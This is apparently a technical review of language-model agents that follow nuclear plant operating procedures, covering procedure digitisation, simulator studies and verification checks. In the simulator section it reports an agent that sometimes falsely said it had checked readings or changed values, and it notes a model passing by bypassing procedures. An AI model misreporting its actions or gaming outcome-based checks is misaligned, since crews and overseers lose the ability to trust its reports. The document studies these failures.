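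Accuracy can also fall faster than the formula predicts. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested 11 fairly small models on chains of nested functions, in which each function's result is the input to the next. The models got 88% to 100% of single functions right. If errors were independent, even the weakest model would have got 36% of eight-function chains right, but the best got only 15%. When the models worked out one function at a time, eight of them improved to between 43% and 99%, while the other three hardly improved. Splitting the work helped here because each function needed only the previous result. It had the opposite effect on the referral abuse procedure, where agents needed to look ahead.

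### Why errors are not independent

Suppose an agent runs a 30-step procedure 100 times and gets 99% of the steps right, making 30 errors in 3,000 steps. If each error falls in a different run, 30 runs fail and the success rate is 70%. If all 30 errors fall in one run because the agent took a wrong branch at the start, the success rate is 99%. The 74% from the formula is therefore close to the lowest possible success rate at that accuracy.

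It also matters which runs fail. An agent that always uses the normal setpoints in place of the adverse ones will fail whenever containment conditions are adverse and the difference affects the answer. If such events make up a small part of the test, the average stays high even though the agent fails in the accidents where the crew needs the adverse setpoints. The 70 failed repeats in *Confidently Wrong* are an example of an error that depends on the case. Running the same model again, or taking a majority vote of several runs, would have returned the same wrong answers.

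Errors also spread from one step to the next. In Ginna's procedure, a wrong reading of containment pressure gives the wrong setpoints for subcooling, pressuriser level and coolant pressure. All three checks may then agree, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

Many errors do no harm. If an agent forgets to check that two service water pumps are running, and they are, nothing happens. Other errors leave time to recover. If an agent fails to restore letdown, the pressuriser level rises, and someone watching the level can find the missed step. Sending power back into damaged equipment, as the crew at Robinson did, leaves no time to correct the error.

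If the crew caught half of an agent's errors before they had any effect, an accuracy of 99% per step would effectively rise to 99.5%, and 86% of 30-step runs would succeed. If the crew caught nine in ten errors, 97% of runs would succeed. These figures assume that the crew notices every kind of error equally well, though a skipped page is easier to spot than a plausible but outdated setpoint.

### How far the results apply to nuclear procedures

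Nuclear procedures are in some respects easier to follow than the procedures in these benchmarks. Their writers follow a guide that fixes the meaning of IF, WHEN and THEN, and they name the exact equipment and setpoint. SOP-Bench deliberately leaves much of this vague. When Schabert and Peters rewrote its procedures with exact tool names, thresholds and instructions for unusual cases, the score of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83%, although the model reached some of the additional correct answers by bypassing the procedure. Adding words such as MUST and SHOULD alone made almost no difference. Nuclear procedures already include most of the details that helped. They also use a narrower vocabulary. Some errors in SOP-Maze came from failing to detect sarcasm, which an agent reading plant instruments would not have to do.

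Responding to a changing plant is harder than following the text of a procedure, and SOP-Bench does not test it. Its tools return values that the researchers stored before the run, so nothing deteriorates while the agent works, and a wrong action has no effect on later readings. Claude 4 Opus took an average of 88 seconds per task as a ReAct agent, and the delay did not lower its score. In an emergency, containment pressure could cross 4 psig in that time and change the setpoints. Neither SOP-Bench nor SOP-Maze tests whether an agent returns to a step when a condition is later met, or keeps monitoring a criterion while it works on something else.

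Models' training data also contains far more text about customer service than about emergency reactor operation. Few plant procedures are public, and the available copies are often old or come from another plant. Training therefore gives an agent little reliable information for interpreting an unclear step.

*SupChain-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of supply-chain tasks, found large differences in reliability between models. The best tool-calling results came from a system that wrote its own procedures instead of using the ones supplied. A nuclear plant can't use this method because its crew has to use the approved revision, even if an agent could follow a procedure it wrote itself more reliably.

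## Converting paper procedures into machine-readable steps

An agent that reads a procedure during an event has to interpret every condition then, and it may interpret the same condition differently next time. A plant could instead use a language model to convert each procedure once, in advance, into structured data. People would compare the result with the approved text, and ordinary software would run it, so the same plant readings would always lead to the same step.

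If the model turned an OR into an AND during conversion and the reviewers missed it, every crew that used the step would get the same wrong answer until someone noticed. Converting procedures in advance is safer than having the model read them during an event only if reviewers, who have weeks instead of minutes, find most of the errors.

### Rules for recognising a step

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) demonstrated a converter called OPENS, short for Operating Procedure Extender for Novel Systems, in 2020. It uses hand-written rules and no language model. Whitmore (2022), in *Procedure Parsing*, describes four phases:

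1. The program unpacks a Word file and keeps the text, the numbering and the references to tables, but drops fonts and margins.
2. It splits the text into small units, such as step numbers and words.
3. It combines the units into steps, substeps, notes and cautions, and arranges them in a tree that records which note or table belongs to which step.
4. It checks the tree and writes it out in a text format that other programs can read.

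The rules form a context-free grammar, in which each rule applies regardless of the surrounding text. In Whitmore's example, a substep number is a lower-case letter followed by punctuation, and a substep is a substep number followed by text. A line that starts with "b." is therefore a substep, whether it comes under Step 3 or Step 30.

A grammar gives the same output for the same file, and an engineer can trace any error to a rule. But it recognises only the patterns its programmer anticipated, so a rule written only for "Go to Step 7" would miss "Proceed to Step 7". Writer's guides limit this variation, although older procedures can still differ in layout and format.

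Whitmore expected OPENS to convert several procedures in seconds but reported no test of its accuracy. Whitmore also suggested that language processing could later correct grammatical errors, but the plant would have to review even a corrected comma in an approved procedure. INL offers the program on its *OPENS* page to plants that still work from paper.

*Auto Procedure Parsing* (Xing, 2022), an intern's project at the laboratory, used a small trained language model instead of fixed rules to label the equipment, actions, plant variables and references in a 20-step startup procedure. About 55% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found about 57% of the labels it should have. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 80%, probably because that figure also counts the many words that need no label. A converter with this error rate would identify the wrong valve, or miss the valve, in many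 steps.

### Rebuilding procedures with language models

In July 2026, Kim, Ulrich and colleagues from the laboratory presented newer work, *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models*, at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment. Their method gives the model explicit constraints on the output format and the hierarchy, such as which substeps belong to which step. The researchers then compare the output with reference versions prepared by people and use the errors to refine both the rules and the output. The conference required only an abstract and a talk, and the abstract gives no error rates and does not name the procedures.

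In *Beyond Digitization*, Ulrich, Kim and colleagues tried several ways of organising the conversion. They report that human-in-the-loop prompt refinement produced the outputs closest to the source documents. In this approach, a person inspects the output, rewrites the model's instructions to prevent the errors, and runs the conversion again. The abstract does not give the size of the advantage or specify whether the remaining errors affected the layout or the logic.

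Refining the prompt can improve every later conversion, while correcting the output repairs only one procedure. But refining the prompt can also cause new errors. In the test on spacecraft certification rules, a longer prompt removed three errors and added 20. A plant would therefore have to repeat its earlier conversions after each change to the prompt, and set some procedures aside for a final test.

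Reference versions are scarce because each one is a conversion that people have already done, and a plant that had one for every procedure would not need the model. Measured accuracy will therefore come from a sample, and the model may be less accurate on a procedure with an unusual layout.

The choice of data structure also affects errors. OPENS builds a tree, in which each substep has one parent. Jumps between steps and work that the crew defers don't follow this parent-child structure, and the Idaho researchers now also use knowledge graphs, which can link any item to any other. Ulrich and Kim's group found that the structure influences how the people doing the conversion interpret branches, parallel actions and contingencies. They concluded that no single structure suits both efficient conversion and use in operation.

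### One step as a data object

A data object is a record with named fields that a program can read. The table below shows one for Step 8 of Ginna's procedure for stopping safety injection. In this step, the crew monitors whether the pumps have to restart.

| Field | Content for Step 8 | If the object omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Ginna, SI termination, Revision 8, Step 8 | Nobody can tell which plant, procedure or revision the step came from |
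| Source wording | The exact text of both columns | Reviewers and crews cannot compare the logic with the approved words |
| Condition | Subcooling margin above 0°F AND pressuriser level above 5% (30% in adverse containment) | Without the adverse setpoint, the software accepts a level of 20% when containment pressure is 5 psig |
| Expected response | Both parts of the condition hold, and the pumps stay off | The software can display the readings but cannot judge them |
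| Response not obtained | Restart the pumps if the margin disappears; if the level is low, try the charging pumps first | The software detects the problem but offers no action |
| Transition | Step 9, or Step 1 of the loss-of-coolant procedure after a restart | After a restart, the software continues to Step 9, where the steps assume that the pumps are off |
| Continuous action | Yes | The software checks once and does not notice a lost margin until Step 30 |

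Constraints on the output format can prevent some of these omissions. For example, a program can reject any object that has no transition. But it cannot determine from the format whether the transition is correct, and it would accept either 5% or 54% as a pressuriser setpoint. Some steps also have no alternative response, so if the program requires that field, the model may invent one.

Some steps need more than seven fields. A step that the crew may put off also needs fields for the condition that brings them back to it and the work still to do. Transitions need a type to distinguish "go to" from "refer to". Cautions and notes need a scope. For example, the note that suspends the status tree rule during a loss of all AC power covers the whole procedure. If it were attached only to Step 1, the rule would apply again at Step 2.

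A transition between steps can fail in a machine-readable procedure. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) represents steps, logic and equipment as separate, linked items in a graph. In Step 2.3 of its simulator procedure, the operator checks whether feedwater flow has returned. If it has, the procedure ends, and if not, the operator goes to Step 3.1. When a language model selected the "false" branch at this step, the framework's software rejected the choice because it found no valid transition in the graph. The graph may have lacked a branch that the written step contains, or the model may have output its choice in a form that the software did not recognise. In a control room, either fault would leave the crew unable to move past the step.

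### What reviewers have to establish

Reviewers have to confirm that every step is present, that the logic and values match the approved text, and that each object points back to the revision it came from.

Counting the main steps is not enough to check that a converted procedure is complete. *Data-Driven Reduced-Order Models of Control Room Procedural Execution*, by Karnik, Kim and colleagues, analyses a converted procedure for a loss of all AC power, EOP-EPP-001, and lists 85 items in it: 36 main steps, 32 substeps and 17 response-not-obtained actions. A converter could omit all the substeps and response-not-obtained actions, which are more than half of the items, and still produce all 36 main steps.

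Two of the response-not-obtained actions in their list have labels that point to substeps 16a and 29a, but neither substep is in the list. A reviewer would want to investigate this. It may be only a labelling convention, or the conversion may have kept the alternative actions but lost the checks that lead to them. A program can find such mismatches by confirming that every alternative has a parent step and every transition has a destination.

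Running a converted procedure is only a weak test of its logic. Karnik and colleagues chose seven plant conditions that can be true or false, such as whether the emergency diesel generators are available. Of the 128 possible combinations, 96 are physically possible, and their software followed the procedure through each of those. They were studying patterns in the routes, not testing the conversion. If an alternative response had pointed to the wrong step, all 96 runs could still have finished. Reviewers therefore need to work out the correct route from the approved text first, then compare it with the route the software takes.

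Testers also need to choose the cases carefully. In the 96 runs, most steps appeared almost every time, and the differences came from a few branches and alternative responses. A large set of ordinary scenarios would mostly repeat the common steps and seldom test the rare branches. The runs also went through each "return to" loop only once, stopped at every transfer to another procedure and kept no record of time, so they would not reveal a missing continuous-action flag or a return to the wrong document.

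Reviewers have to compare every number, unit and comparison sign with the controlled file. A scan is a poor reference because the conversion may contain the same scanning errors, so the comparison would not reveal them.

Seven fields for each of the 85 items in EOP-EPP-001 would make 595 entries. If the model got 99% of them right, about six would be wrong. If a reviewer then caught 90% of the errors, there would still be roughly a 45% chance that at least one remained. A second reviewer who independently caught 90% of the rest would reduce the chance to about 6%. In practice, two reviewers would probably overlook some of the same errors, such as a plausible setpoint from an older revision.

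Digital procedures need some content that the paper versions lack. *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, by Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, describes a trial for DOME, a facility in Idaho for testing very small reactors. The team converted three paper procedures for use in a vendor's software. The writers had to decide how to group steps, what operators must confirm or enter, what the system records and how much of the surrounding text stays visible. The paper procedures leave these choices open, so comparing the digital version with the paper one cannot settle them. Ulrich and colleagues' slides quote a comment from the project that "you almost have to be an operator to build these."

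The DOME team also found that a change to the branching logic can alter what the software does while leaving the words on the screen almost the same. A reviewer who compares only the words would approve the change without noticing it. The team therefore produced a static PDF for review and records. To be useful, the PDF has to show the branch conditions, required inputs and recorded fields as well as the text. Plants also need a way to keep the PDF consistent with the running software, or the approved document will describe a version that the crew no longer uses.

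### When the plant revises the procedure

A converted procedure is out of date as soon as a new revision of the original takes effect. Suppose the plant changes the pressuriser level in Ginna's Step 15 from 13% to 15%. The old number appears in both the check and the condition for returning to Step 16. If someone updated only the check, a level of 14% would fail it but still meet the old condition, so the software would send the crew straight back to Step 16.

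Inserting a step can cause errors elsewhere in the procedure. For example, when instrument air is out, Step 14a sends the crew to Step 19 and defers Steps 14 to 18 until the air returns. If the plant adds a step after Step 16, the old Step 19 becomes Step 20. A transition that still pointed to Step 19 would then take the crew to the old Step 18, which should have been deferred. Permanent internal identifiers, separate from the printed numbers, would avoid this error.

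When a procedure is revised, the plant could edit the affected machine-readable objects by hand or run the whole conversion again. A new run may change steps that the revision did not touch, especially if the plant has replaced the model since the last run. Someone should compare the old and new objects field by field and check that every difference matches a marked change in the revision. Any difference that does not is either a new error or the correction of an old one that the first review missed.

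The paper and digital versions of a revised procedure have to take effect together. If the paper version is ready first, the plant has to withdraw the old digital version and let the crew work from paper until the new digital version has been reviewed. For an urgent revision, perhaps one that corrects a dangerous step, this is better than holding back the paper version until the conversion is done.

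The DOME project created a template for new procedures, and its researchers are considering smaller reusable blocks. Shared blocks make updates faster but spread mistakes further, because a correction to one block would reach every procedure that contains it, including any in which the old wording was right. The researchers built their first proof of concept for reusable objects with a technical specification, and they plan to trace technical specifications through digital procedures. If an amendment lowered a leakage limit from 500 to 150 gallons a day, this tracing could identify every step that used the old limit.

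### Rearranging steps during an event

Once each step is a data object, software can check its conditions against live readings and show only the steps that apply. Kang and Lee's *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs* presents one such system, the Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS), from UNIST, a South Korean university. EGIS selects tasks with fixed rules and does not use a language model.

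Kang and Lee divided each step of a simulator's emergency procedures into a condition and a task, then grouped the tasks by plant system and safety function. Their system, EGIS, puts the checks on safety injection signals, valves, pumps and flow in one block, whereas the paper procedures spread them over many steps. EGIS shows a task when plant conditions require it and removes it once it is complete.

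The argument for this design is that crews spend less time searching for relevant steps and rejecting irrelevant ones. In the simulator's initial emergency procedure, 19 of the 22 steps were common tasks that most of the procedures repeat. EGIS could also help crews return to unfinished steps. At Ginna, a system that continuously checked every condition would have shown the postponed Step 5e as soon as instrument air was restored.

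Seven graduate students in nuclear engineering each handled a simulated loss of coolant twice, once with paper procedures and once with EGIS. Their average time was 24 minutes 8 seconds with paper and 12 minutes 30 seconds with EGIS. They made eight errors with paper and none with EGIS.

The error counts are hard to compare, because the researchers could observe 36 tasks per student with paper but only six with EGIS. On those six tasks, the students made two errors in 42 attempts with paper. Even if EGIS had no effect on the error rate, there was about a 13% chance that the students would make no errors with it. One student made five of the eight errors. Both runs also used the same scenario, so practice may explain some of the time saved if most students started with paper. Kang and Lee describe the study as an initial validation and call for tests with professional operators and other accidents.

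EGIS also assumes that a separate AI module diagnoses the accident, which removed three diagnostic tasks from the students' work. Kang and Lee treat the diagnosis as supplementary information. Yet some tasks, such as isolating a steam generator with a broken tube, appear only after a diagnosis has identified the affected generator. A wrong diagnosis could hide the task the crew needs, which is the weakness symptom-based procedures were meant to remove.

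A more general objection is that the crew no longer follows the sequence the plant validated. Some steps must be done in a fixed order. At Ginna, for example, the crew isolates the boric acid tanks before opening a new water source. If software displays five tasks at once, the crew can do them in 120 orders. A US plant that has to evaluate a single change of order under 10 CFR 50.59 would need to show that every order the software allows is acceptable.

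Designers could write the necessary order into the conditions, so that the task of opening the new water source appears only after the tanks are isolated. They would first have to know why each step is where it is, and a procedure does not always give the reason. The plant would also have to validate the rules that select the tasks, not only the tasks themselves.

Hiding steps creates a further risk when an instrument fails. If a faulty sensor shows enough feedwater flow, the system does not display the task of restoring flow. A crew using a paper procedure might read the same faulty sensor, but the step would at least prompt them to check the flow, and they could compare it with the steam generator level. Operators can manually change a task's status in EGIS, but they have little reason to look for a task that is not on the screen.

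A more cautious design would keep every step visible in its approved order and mark the ones that apply. Ulrich and colleagues list this kind of support, including automatic tracking of completed and pending steps, among the advantages of digital procedures. Crews would have more to read than with EGIS, but they could see which steps the software had left unmarked and check the instruments to see whether any of those steps applied.

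## Agents that follow procedures in reactor simulators

Converting a procedure in advance sets the logic of each step, but a person or program still has to carry out the steps while the plant changes. An agent can do this in a reactor simulator without endangering anyone. If it withdraws a control rod, the power rises, and it has to take its next step from the new power level. The business benchmarks use stored answers and don't include this kind of feedback.

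A simulator also makes it easy to judge a run by the final state of the plant. But an agent can reach a good state after misreading the procedure, and most published studies do not check for that.

### The Korean operating assistant

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute gave a language model agent a set of documents, control functions and a module that predicts plant readings. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. In one, the agent had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, a neutron absorber, in the reactor coolant. In the other, it had to write a new procedure that paralleled an existing manual.

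Cha's slides for *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (2026) report success rates of 96.67% for abnormal situations and 100% for creating procedures. The first figure would fit 29 successes in 30 attempts, but the slides do not state the number of attempts or who judged them.

Neither task separately tests how well an agent reads an approved text. The agent can solve the anomaly with any action that restores the boron concentration, whichever passage it relied on. Writing a new procedure is closer to a procedure writer's work than to a crew's.

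The group's simulator is a teaching program that the International Atomic Energy Agency distributes. It models the basic behaviour of a small pressurised water reactor with an electrical output of 45 megawatts. The agent's tools read and change values directly in the simulator's memory, so the agent does not have to find controls on a screen.

Three of the four researchers described a related system in more detail at a conference in May 2025 (Lee, Kim and Yu, *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*). The system divides the work among a supervisor, a monitoring agent and an agent that works through written procedures. The researchers took their tasks from the simulator's Exercise Book, which is training material and not a controlled plant document.

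In the heat-up test, a person and the agent each brought the reactor to 8% power ten times. The agent was about 7% faster and took around 1,500 seconds every time, while the person took between 1,500 and 1,700. The agent's consistency may have little to do with reading, because the programmers had already written a heat-up function that carries out several operations after a single command. The model may only have had to call that function.

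Another test did use a written procedure. The agent had to check several readings, lower the power to 90% and raise it back to 100%, asking the user for confirmation before each step. The power followed the planned course. But the agent occasionally reported checking a reading or changing a value when it had not, and carried out the step only after the user repeated the instruction. It also lacked functions for reading some variables. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily tell whether the agent had performed every step perfectly.

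In a control room, a false report of this kind could be worse than an obvious omission, because a colleague can do a check that is visibly missing but will probably skip one that the agent has reported as done.

### A 26-step restart

The paper behind Cha's slides comes closer to testing whether an agent can follow a procedure. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o trip the simulated reactor, restart it and return it to full power. A search tool gave the model passages from the procedure, which has 26 steps and 66 separate actions. The software checked each command against preset safety limits.

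The researchers compared a single agent with a team of three, running each design 100 times. In the team, a planner searched the procedure and drafted actions, a leader approved or rejected them, and an executor carried them out.

| Average result | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | 66.12% | 78.46% |
| Procedure searches per run | 61 | 12 |
| Time per run | 228 seconds | 220 seconds |
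| Cost per run | $0.21 | $0.33 |

Cha and colleagues define the completion rate as the percentage of scenarios completed successfully, but 100 runs that each succeed or fail cannot give the rates of 66.12% for the single agent and 78.46% for the team. The rates do match percentages of the 2,600 steps in 100 runs (1,719 and 2,040 steps). If the rates were calculated that way, the single agent completed about 17 of the 26 steps in an average run, and the team about 20.

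The number of runs that reached full power could then be much lower than one would expect from the rates. Most failures occurred in Steps 14 to 26, where the agent starts the chain reaction and raises the power. If every run got through the first 13 steps, at most 32 of the single agent's runs and 56 of the team's could have finished.

The single agent failed mostly because later text in its conversation displaced limits it had retrieved earlier. It could read a limit correctly at Step 14 and no longer apply it at Step 19. The team had less trouble with this, but its leader sometimes kept rejecting plans until the planner ran out of attempts and the run stalled.

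*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* analyses the action records for the same task and reports identical completion rates. It adds a third kind of failure, in which the agent skips a verification, and finds that each feature of the team design reduces some failures but introduces others. A plant may prefer a stalled run to one that continues without a limit, even though both lower the completion rate.

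All the agents used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the leader could have misread a condition the same way the planner did and approved the mistake. Newer models may keep track of earlier limits better.

In the restart test, the agent had to retrieve procedure steps and carry them out in order, which is part of what a crew does with a procedure. But Cha and colleagues do not explain what their software accepted as a completed step. If it used only the resulting plant readings, an agent could have skipped a check and still passed. The scenario also included no emergency procedures, which the researchers list as still to be tested.

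### How AutoGraph finds a control

In a digital control room, an operator who understands a step still has to find the right reading or control among many screens. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) built software that finds the right one on a simulator of HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled plant with two reactors and one control room.

A tracking program first records where people click and what is on the screen. The researchers used these records to build a graph by hand. Each item in it is a button, screen or reading, with its name and coordinates, and the links show which screen contains which item. To carry out a step, AutoGraph searches the graph for the item that the step names, traces the route from the starting screen and clicks along it. For a pressure reading labelled 2LBA10CP801C, the route is:

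`start → Flowchart → Nuclear Island System → 2LABDW001 → 2LBA10CP801C`

Six graduate students carried out five tasks with a total of 29 steps, and AutoGraph was faster than the students in every comparison. The fastest student won a reward, but the students had to circle each action on a card before doing it and cross it off afterwards. AutoGraph didn't have to fill in a card, which accounts for some of the difference in speed.

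All 29 steps are checks that a named reading on a named screen has a given value. None has an IF condition, an alternative response or a transition to another procedure. Matching names is enough to find the right item, and the researchers describe no language model in this part of the system. AutoGraph can therefore find the control for an instruction that someone has already interpreted, but the experiment did not test the interpretation.

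### How NuHF-Claw limits advice

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) added estimates of the operator's workload and risk of error to AutoGraph. A classifier first identifies the event from 33 plant readings. AutoGraph then maps the relevant procedure to a route through the screens, and two other programs estimate how likely the operator is to fail on that route.

One of them simulates how a person searches a screen, remembers an instruction and moves the mouse. It uses ACT-R, an established computer model of human cognition, and a language model writes the code for each task. The result is an estimate of how long the operator needs. NuHF-Claw assumes that actual times vary around the estimate in a lognormal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.28. If the median time is *m* and the operator has a fixed time *t*, the chance of not finishing is:

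`1 − Φ(ln(t / m) / 0.28)`

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the AutoGraph study, ACT-R predicted 37 seconds for one pressure check. An operator with that median time would have about a 4% chance of running out of time if 60 seconds were available, and below 0.1% if 90 seconds were.

The other program, KRAIL, uses a language model to assess conditions such as workload and task complexity, and estimates the chance of a mental error. It takes up to 150 seconds, which is a long time when the state of the plant may be changing.

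A "governance safety gate" combines the two estimates in a Bayesian network, a standard method for handling probabilities that depend on one another. The system can help the operator navigate the screens if the risk is low, but if the risk is high it can only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

The gate does not check whether the suggested action matches the procedure. Suppose a step calls for a valve four screens away, and the agent confuses it with a similarly named valve on the current screen. The wrong valve is quicker to find and reach, so the misreading lowers the estimated risk and could lead the gate to apply less scrutiny.

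The risk estimates may also be too low. AutoGraph estimated a 0.82% chance of error for a check of reading 0KBE10CP007, but the students made two errors on it in the experiment. If each of the six students did the check once, the error rate was 33%, about 40 times the estimate. This comparison exaggerates the problem because the researchers chose the check for its errors and the students were not licensed operators. Still, a gate set to intervene at an estimated risk of 1% would not have intervened on this check.

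Xiao and colleagues demonstrated NuHF-Claw using a reactor shutdown procedure and graduate students. They report three students when describing the setup but six when discussing the results. They report that the predicted times closely matched the students' cursor records and that the workload estimates agreed with questionnaires. They do not report how often the gate restricted advice or whether it stopped any wrong advice. Their plans include trials with working crews.

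### Five valves in the text and four on the screen

The NuHF-Claw paper includes the shutdown procedure and the clicks that carry it out. Step 4.1 requires confirmation that five valves are closed, but the published route has only four clicks after the correct screen opens. A separate list of the controls on that route also has only four valves and omits LBH08AA201, the fifth valve in the procedure.

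An earlier step has a similar discrepancy. It tells the operator to reduce feedwater flow, but the route enters a number at a screen position that the paper's list of controls labels "Steam Temperature". Either discrepancy could be a mistake in the paper rather than in the software. In the feedwater step, for example, the label may be wrong.

The route for a conditional step also leaves out the condition. Before entering the shutdown condition, the operator must confirm a steam generator outlet temperature of 571°C, a pressure of 13.9 megapascals and a flow of 36 kilograms a second. The published clicks only open these readings, so another part of the system, or the operator, would have to compare them with the required values.

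None of the reported measurements would reveal that a valve was missing from the route. The predicted time could match the time students took to follow the same incomplete route. The shutdown would also go as planned unless the fifth valve was already open.

### EvoTaskTree and learning from event trees

EvoTaskTree is based on event trees, which engineers use to work out how an accident could develop. A tree starts with an initiating event, such as a large loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*, give an example in which the core melts unless both safety injection and containment spray work. If the initiating event occurs λ times a year and the systems work with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the frequency of a core melt is:

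`λ × P₁ × (1 − P₂) + λ × (1 − P₁) = λ × (1 − P₁ × P₂)`

The first term covers events in which only the spray fails. The second covers every event in which injection fails, because the core then melts whether or not the spray works. The paper wrongly multiplies the second term by (1 − P₂) too, as if the spray also had to fail. If each system works 99% of the time, this error lowers the result from 1.99% of λ to 1%. The agents did not have to calculate frequencies, so the error does not affect their scores.

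Given an initiating event, the agents listed its possible forms, such as the rupture of one tube or several. They then put the later events in order and recommended actions for the operators. The simulated plant was simplified and built with Pygame, a set of programming tools for video games.

During training, one agent answered and another judged the answer. The system stored correct answers in one library and wrong ones in another, then added the most similar example from each to later prompts. It did not retrain the language model. If the judging agent accepted a wrong answer, the system could add that answer to later prompts as a correct example.

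Experts marked the final test. The table below gives GPT-4o's results, using the better of two settings, with and without written reasons.

| Task | Short question | Detailed instructions | EvoTaskTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of the initiating event | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Later events in order | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Recommended actions | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The 100% accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the three cases in the first row. A method with 37% accuracy would have about a 5% chance of getting all three right. For recommended actions, EvoTaskTree beat detailed instructions by one case.

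It is also not entirely clear how much of each recommendation Xiao and colleagues judged. In their training experiments, they judged only the first step because the model's output sometimes stopped midway. In the comparison of methods, they describe answers with too few steps as deficient, which suggests a stricter standard.

EvoTaskTree gave its agents descriptions of the event and of how the plant's systems respond, but no approved procedure to follow. Experts marked the agents' answers by comparing them with reference answers, without considering what the recommended actions would do to a plant. EvoTaskTree therefore tested only whether the agents could write a plausible response, not whether they could read a procedure or control a reactor.

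In the paper's example of a steam line break combined with a tube rupture, the recommendations are plausible but omit a lot. They begin by confirming the diagnosis, which symptom-based procedures do not require. They tell the crew to supply water to "the steam generator" but do not tell it to find and isolate the one with the broken tube. The last item is to begin depressurising and cooling, but it gives no target pressure, cooling rate or criteria for stopping safety injection.

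### Why a good outcome does not prove a correct reading

In the Korean heat-up task, the agent should not significantly exceed a startup rate of 0.5 decades per minute while raising the power. At that rate, power multiplies by ten every two minutes, so going from 0.008% to 8%, which is three decades, takes six minutes.

If an agent overlooks the limit and raises power at 0.7 decades per minute, it reaches the same 8% in about 4 minutes 17 seconds, unless the simulator's automatic shutdown activates first. A test that checked only the final power would pass both runs, and one that also measured speed would give the run that broke the limit a higher score. That run is 103 seconds shorter, which is close to the Korean agent's average lead over the person, though nothing in the paper suggests that the agent gained its lead this way.

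The same misreading could trip the reactor in another run, for instance if power was already rising faster when the agent took over. Whether the agent passed would then depend on the plant's initial state rather than on how well the agent read the procedure.

A bad outcome does not prove that the agent misread its instructions either. In another of the Korean tests, the user told the agent to diagnose the reactor and start a cooldown if it expected a shutdown. The researchers then simulated a steam line break, and the agent identified the fault and started the cooldown. The simulator could not complete the cooldown, and the reactor shut down anyway.

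Some research deliberately judges agents by outcome. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose control rod movements that bring a simulated reactor to a target power. The model came within 1% of the target in 6% of tests when trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% when trained on 100,000.

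The researchers argue that several sequences of rod movements can produce the same power, so a model should not lose marks for choosing a different sequence from the one in its training data. This makes sense for reactor control as an engineering problem, but not for a procedure with a fixed order of steps. The model had no procedure to read, and the researchers present the model as one possible component of a larger system with separate verification.

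To judge how a model read a procedure, researchers need a record of each action and the step it came from. Park and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built a framework that keeps this record, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and a procedure in graph form. For every action the model proposes, the framework logs the current step, the plant state and whether the software accepted the action. It also stores the model's explanation, but the researchers do not treat this as a reliable account of how the model chose the action.

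The framework's software checks that an action is of an allowed type and that the simulator can carry it out. It does not yet check whether the step and its conditions require that action. A person could check this by comparing the log with the approved text, and would see a skipped valve or an excessive startup rate even in a run that ended well.

### The missing comparison with licensed crews

No published study appears to have tested a language model agent on a plant's full emergency procedures in a full-scope simulator and compared it with licensed crews handling the same events. A full-scope simulator reproduces a plant's whole control room, and crews train on one for their own plant.

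Existing experiments each cover only part of such a study. The Tsinghua group used a full-scope simulator, but the participants were students and the tests did not include emergency procedures. Cha and colleagues ran a long procedure 100 times, but on a teaching simulator and without a human comparison. None of these experiments tested how an agent uses the "response not obtained" column, returns to postponed steps or keeps monitoring the criteria for restarting safety injection.

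Simulated crews cannot fill this gap. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) aims to estimate human reliability by having language models play the members of a control room team. If the simulated crew and the agent used similar models, they might misread the same condition, and their agreement would look like evidence that both were right.

Crew time is one obstacle to a real comparison between the agent and human crews. Researchers would need about 430 runs with the agent and as many with crews to reliably distinguish a 95% success rate from a 90% one. Comparing individual steps would give more information from each run. The events would also have to include some in which a likely misreading leads to a different action, such as a tube rupture with adverse containment conditions.

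## Checks that hold an agent's reading to the governing text

Researchers can compare an agent's log with the procedure after a simulator run, but in a control room the comparison has to happen before the crew acts on the agent's answer. Ordinary program code can do much of this checking, because many misreadings involve the wrong document, inexact wording, or errors in comparisons or clock times. Code is much worse at working out what an operator means by a question, so a practical design combines it with a language model.

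The chain of checks below is a proposed design that no plant is known to have tested as a whole. The evidence for its parts comes mostly from customer-service software and one air-handling plant. The example applies the checks to a limit at the Farley plant in Alabama, where the average air temperature in the containment may not exceed 120°F. Suppose an operator at Unit 1 tells the agent that the air is at about 121°F and asks whether the unit is within the limit and, if not, how long the crew has.

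### Selecting the plant, unit and revision

The program selects the document before the agent reads anything. One copy of the Unit 1 licence on an NRC website is marked Amendment 249, and another NRC copy is marked Amendment 256. The paragraph on maximum power is identical in both, so an agent could not tell from that paragraph which copy is newer.

Checking for the highest amendment number would not work either. NRC's *Technical Specifications*, an older copy of the Farley text, begins with a list of the pages in force. The cover sheet is at Amendment 168 for Unit 1 and 160 for Unit 2, but page 1.1-1 is at 146 and 137. A program that accepted only pages with the latest number would reject page 1.1-1, which was current. Four pairs of amendments in the list changed no pages.

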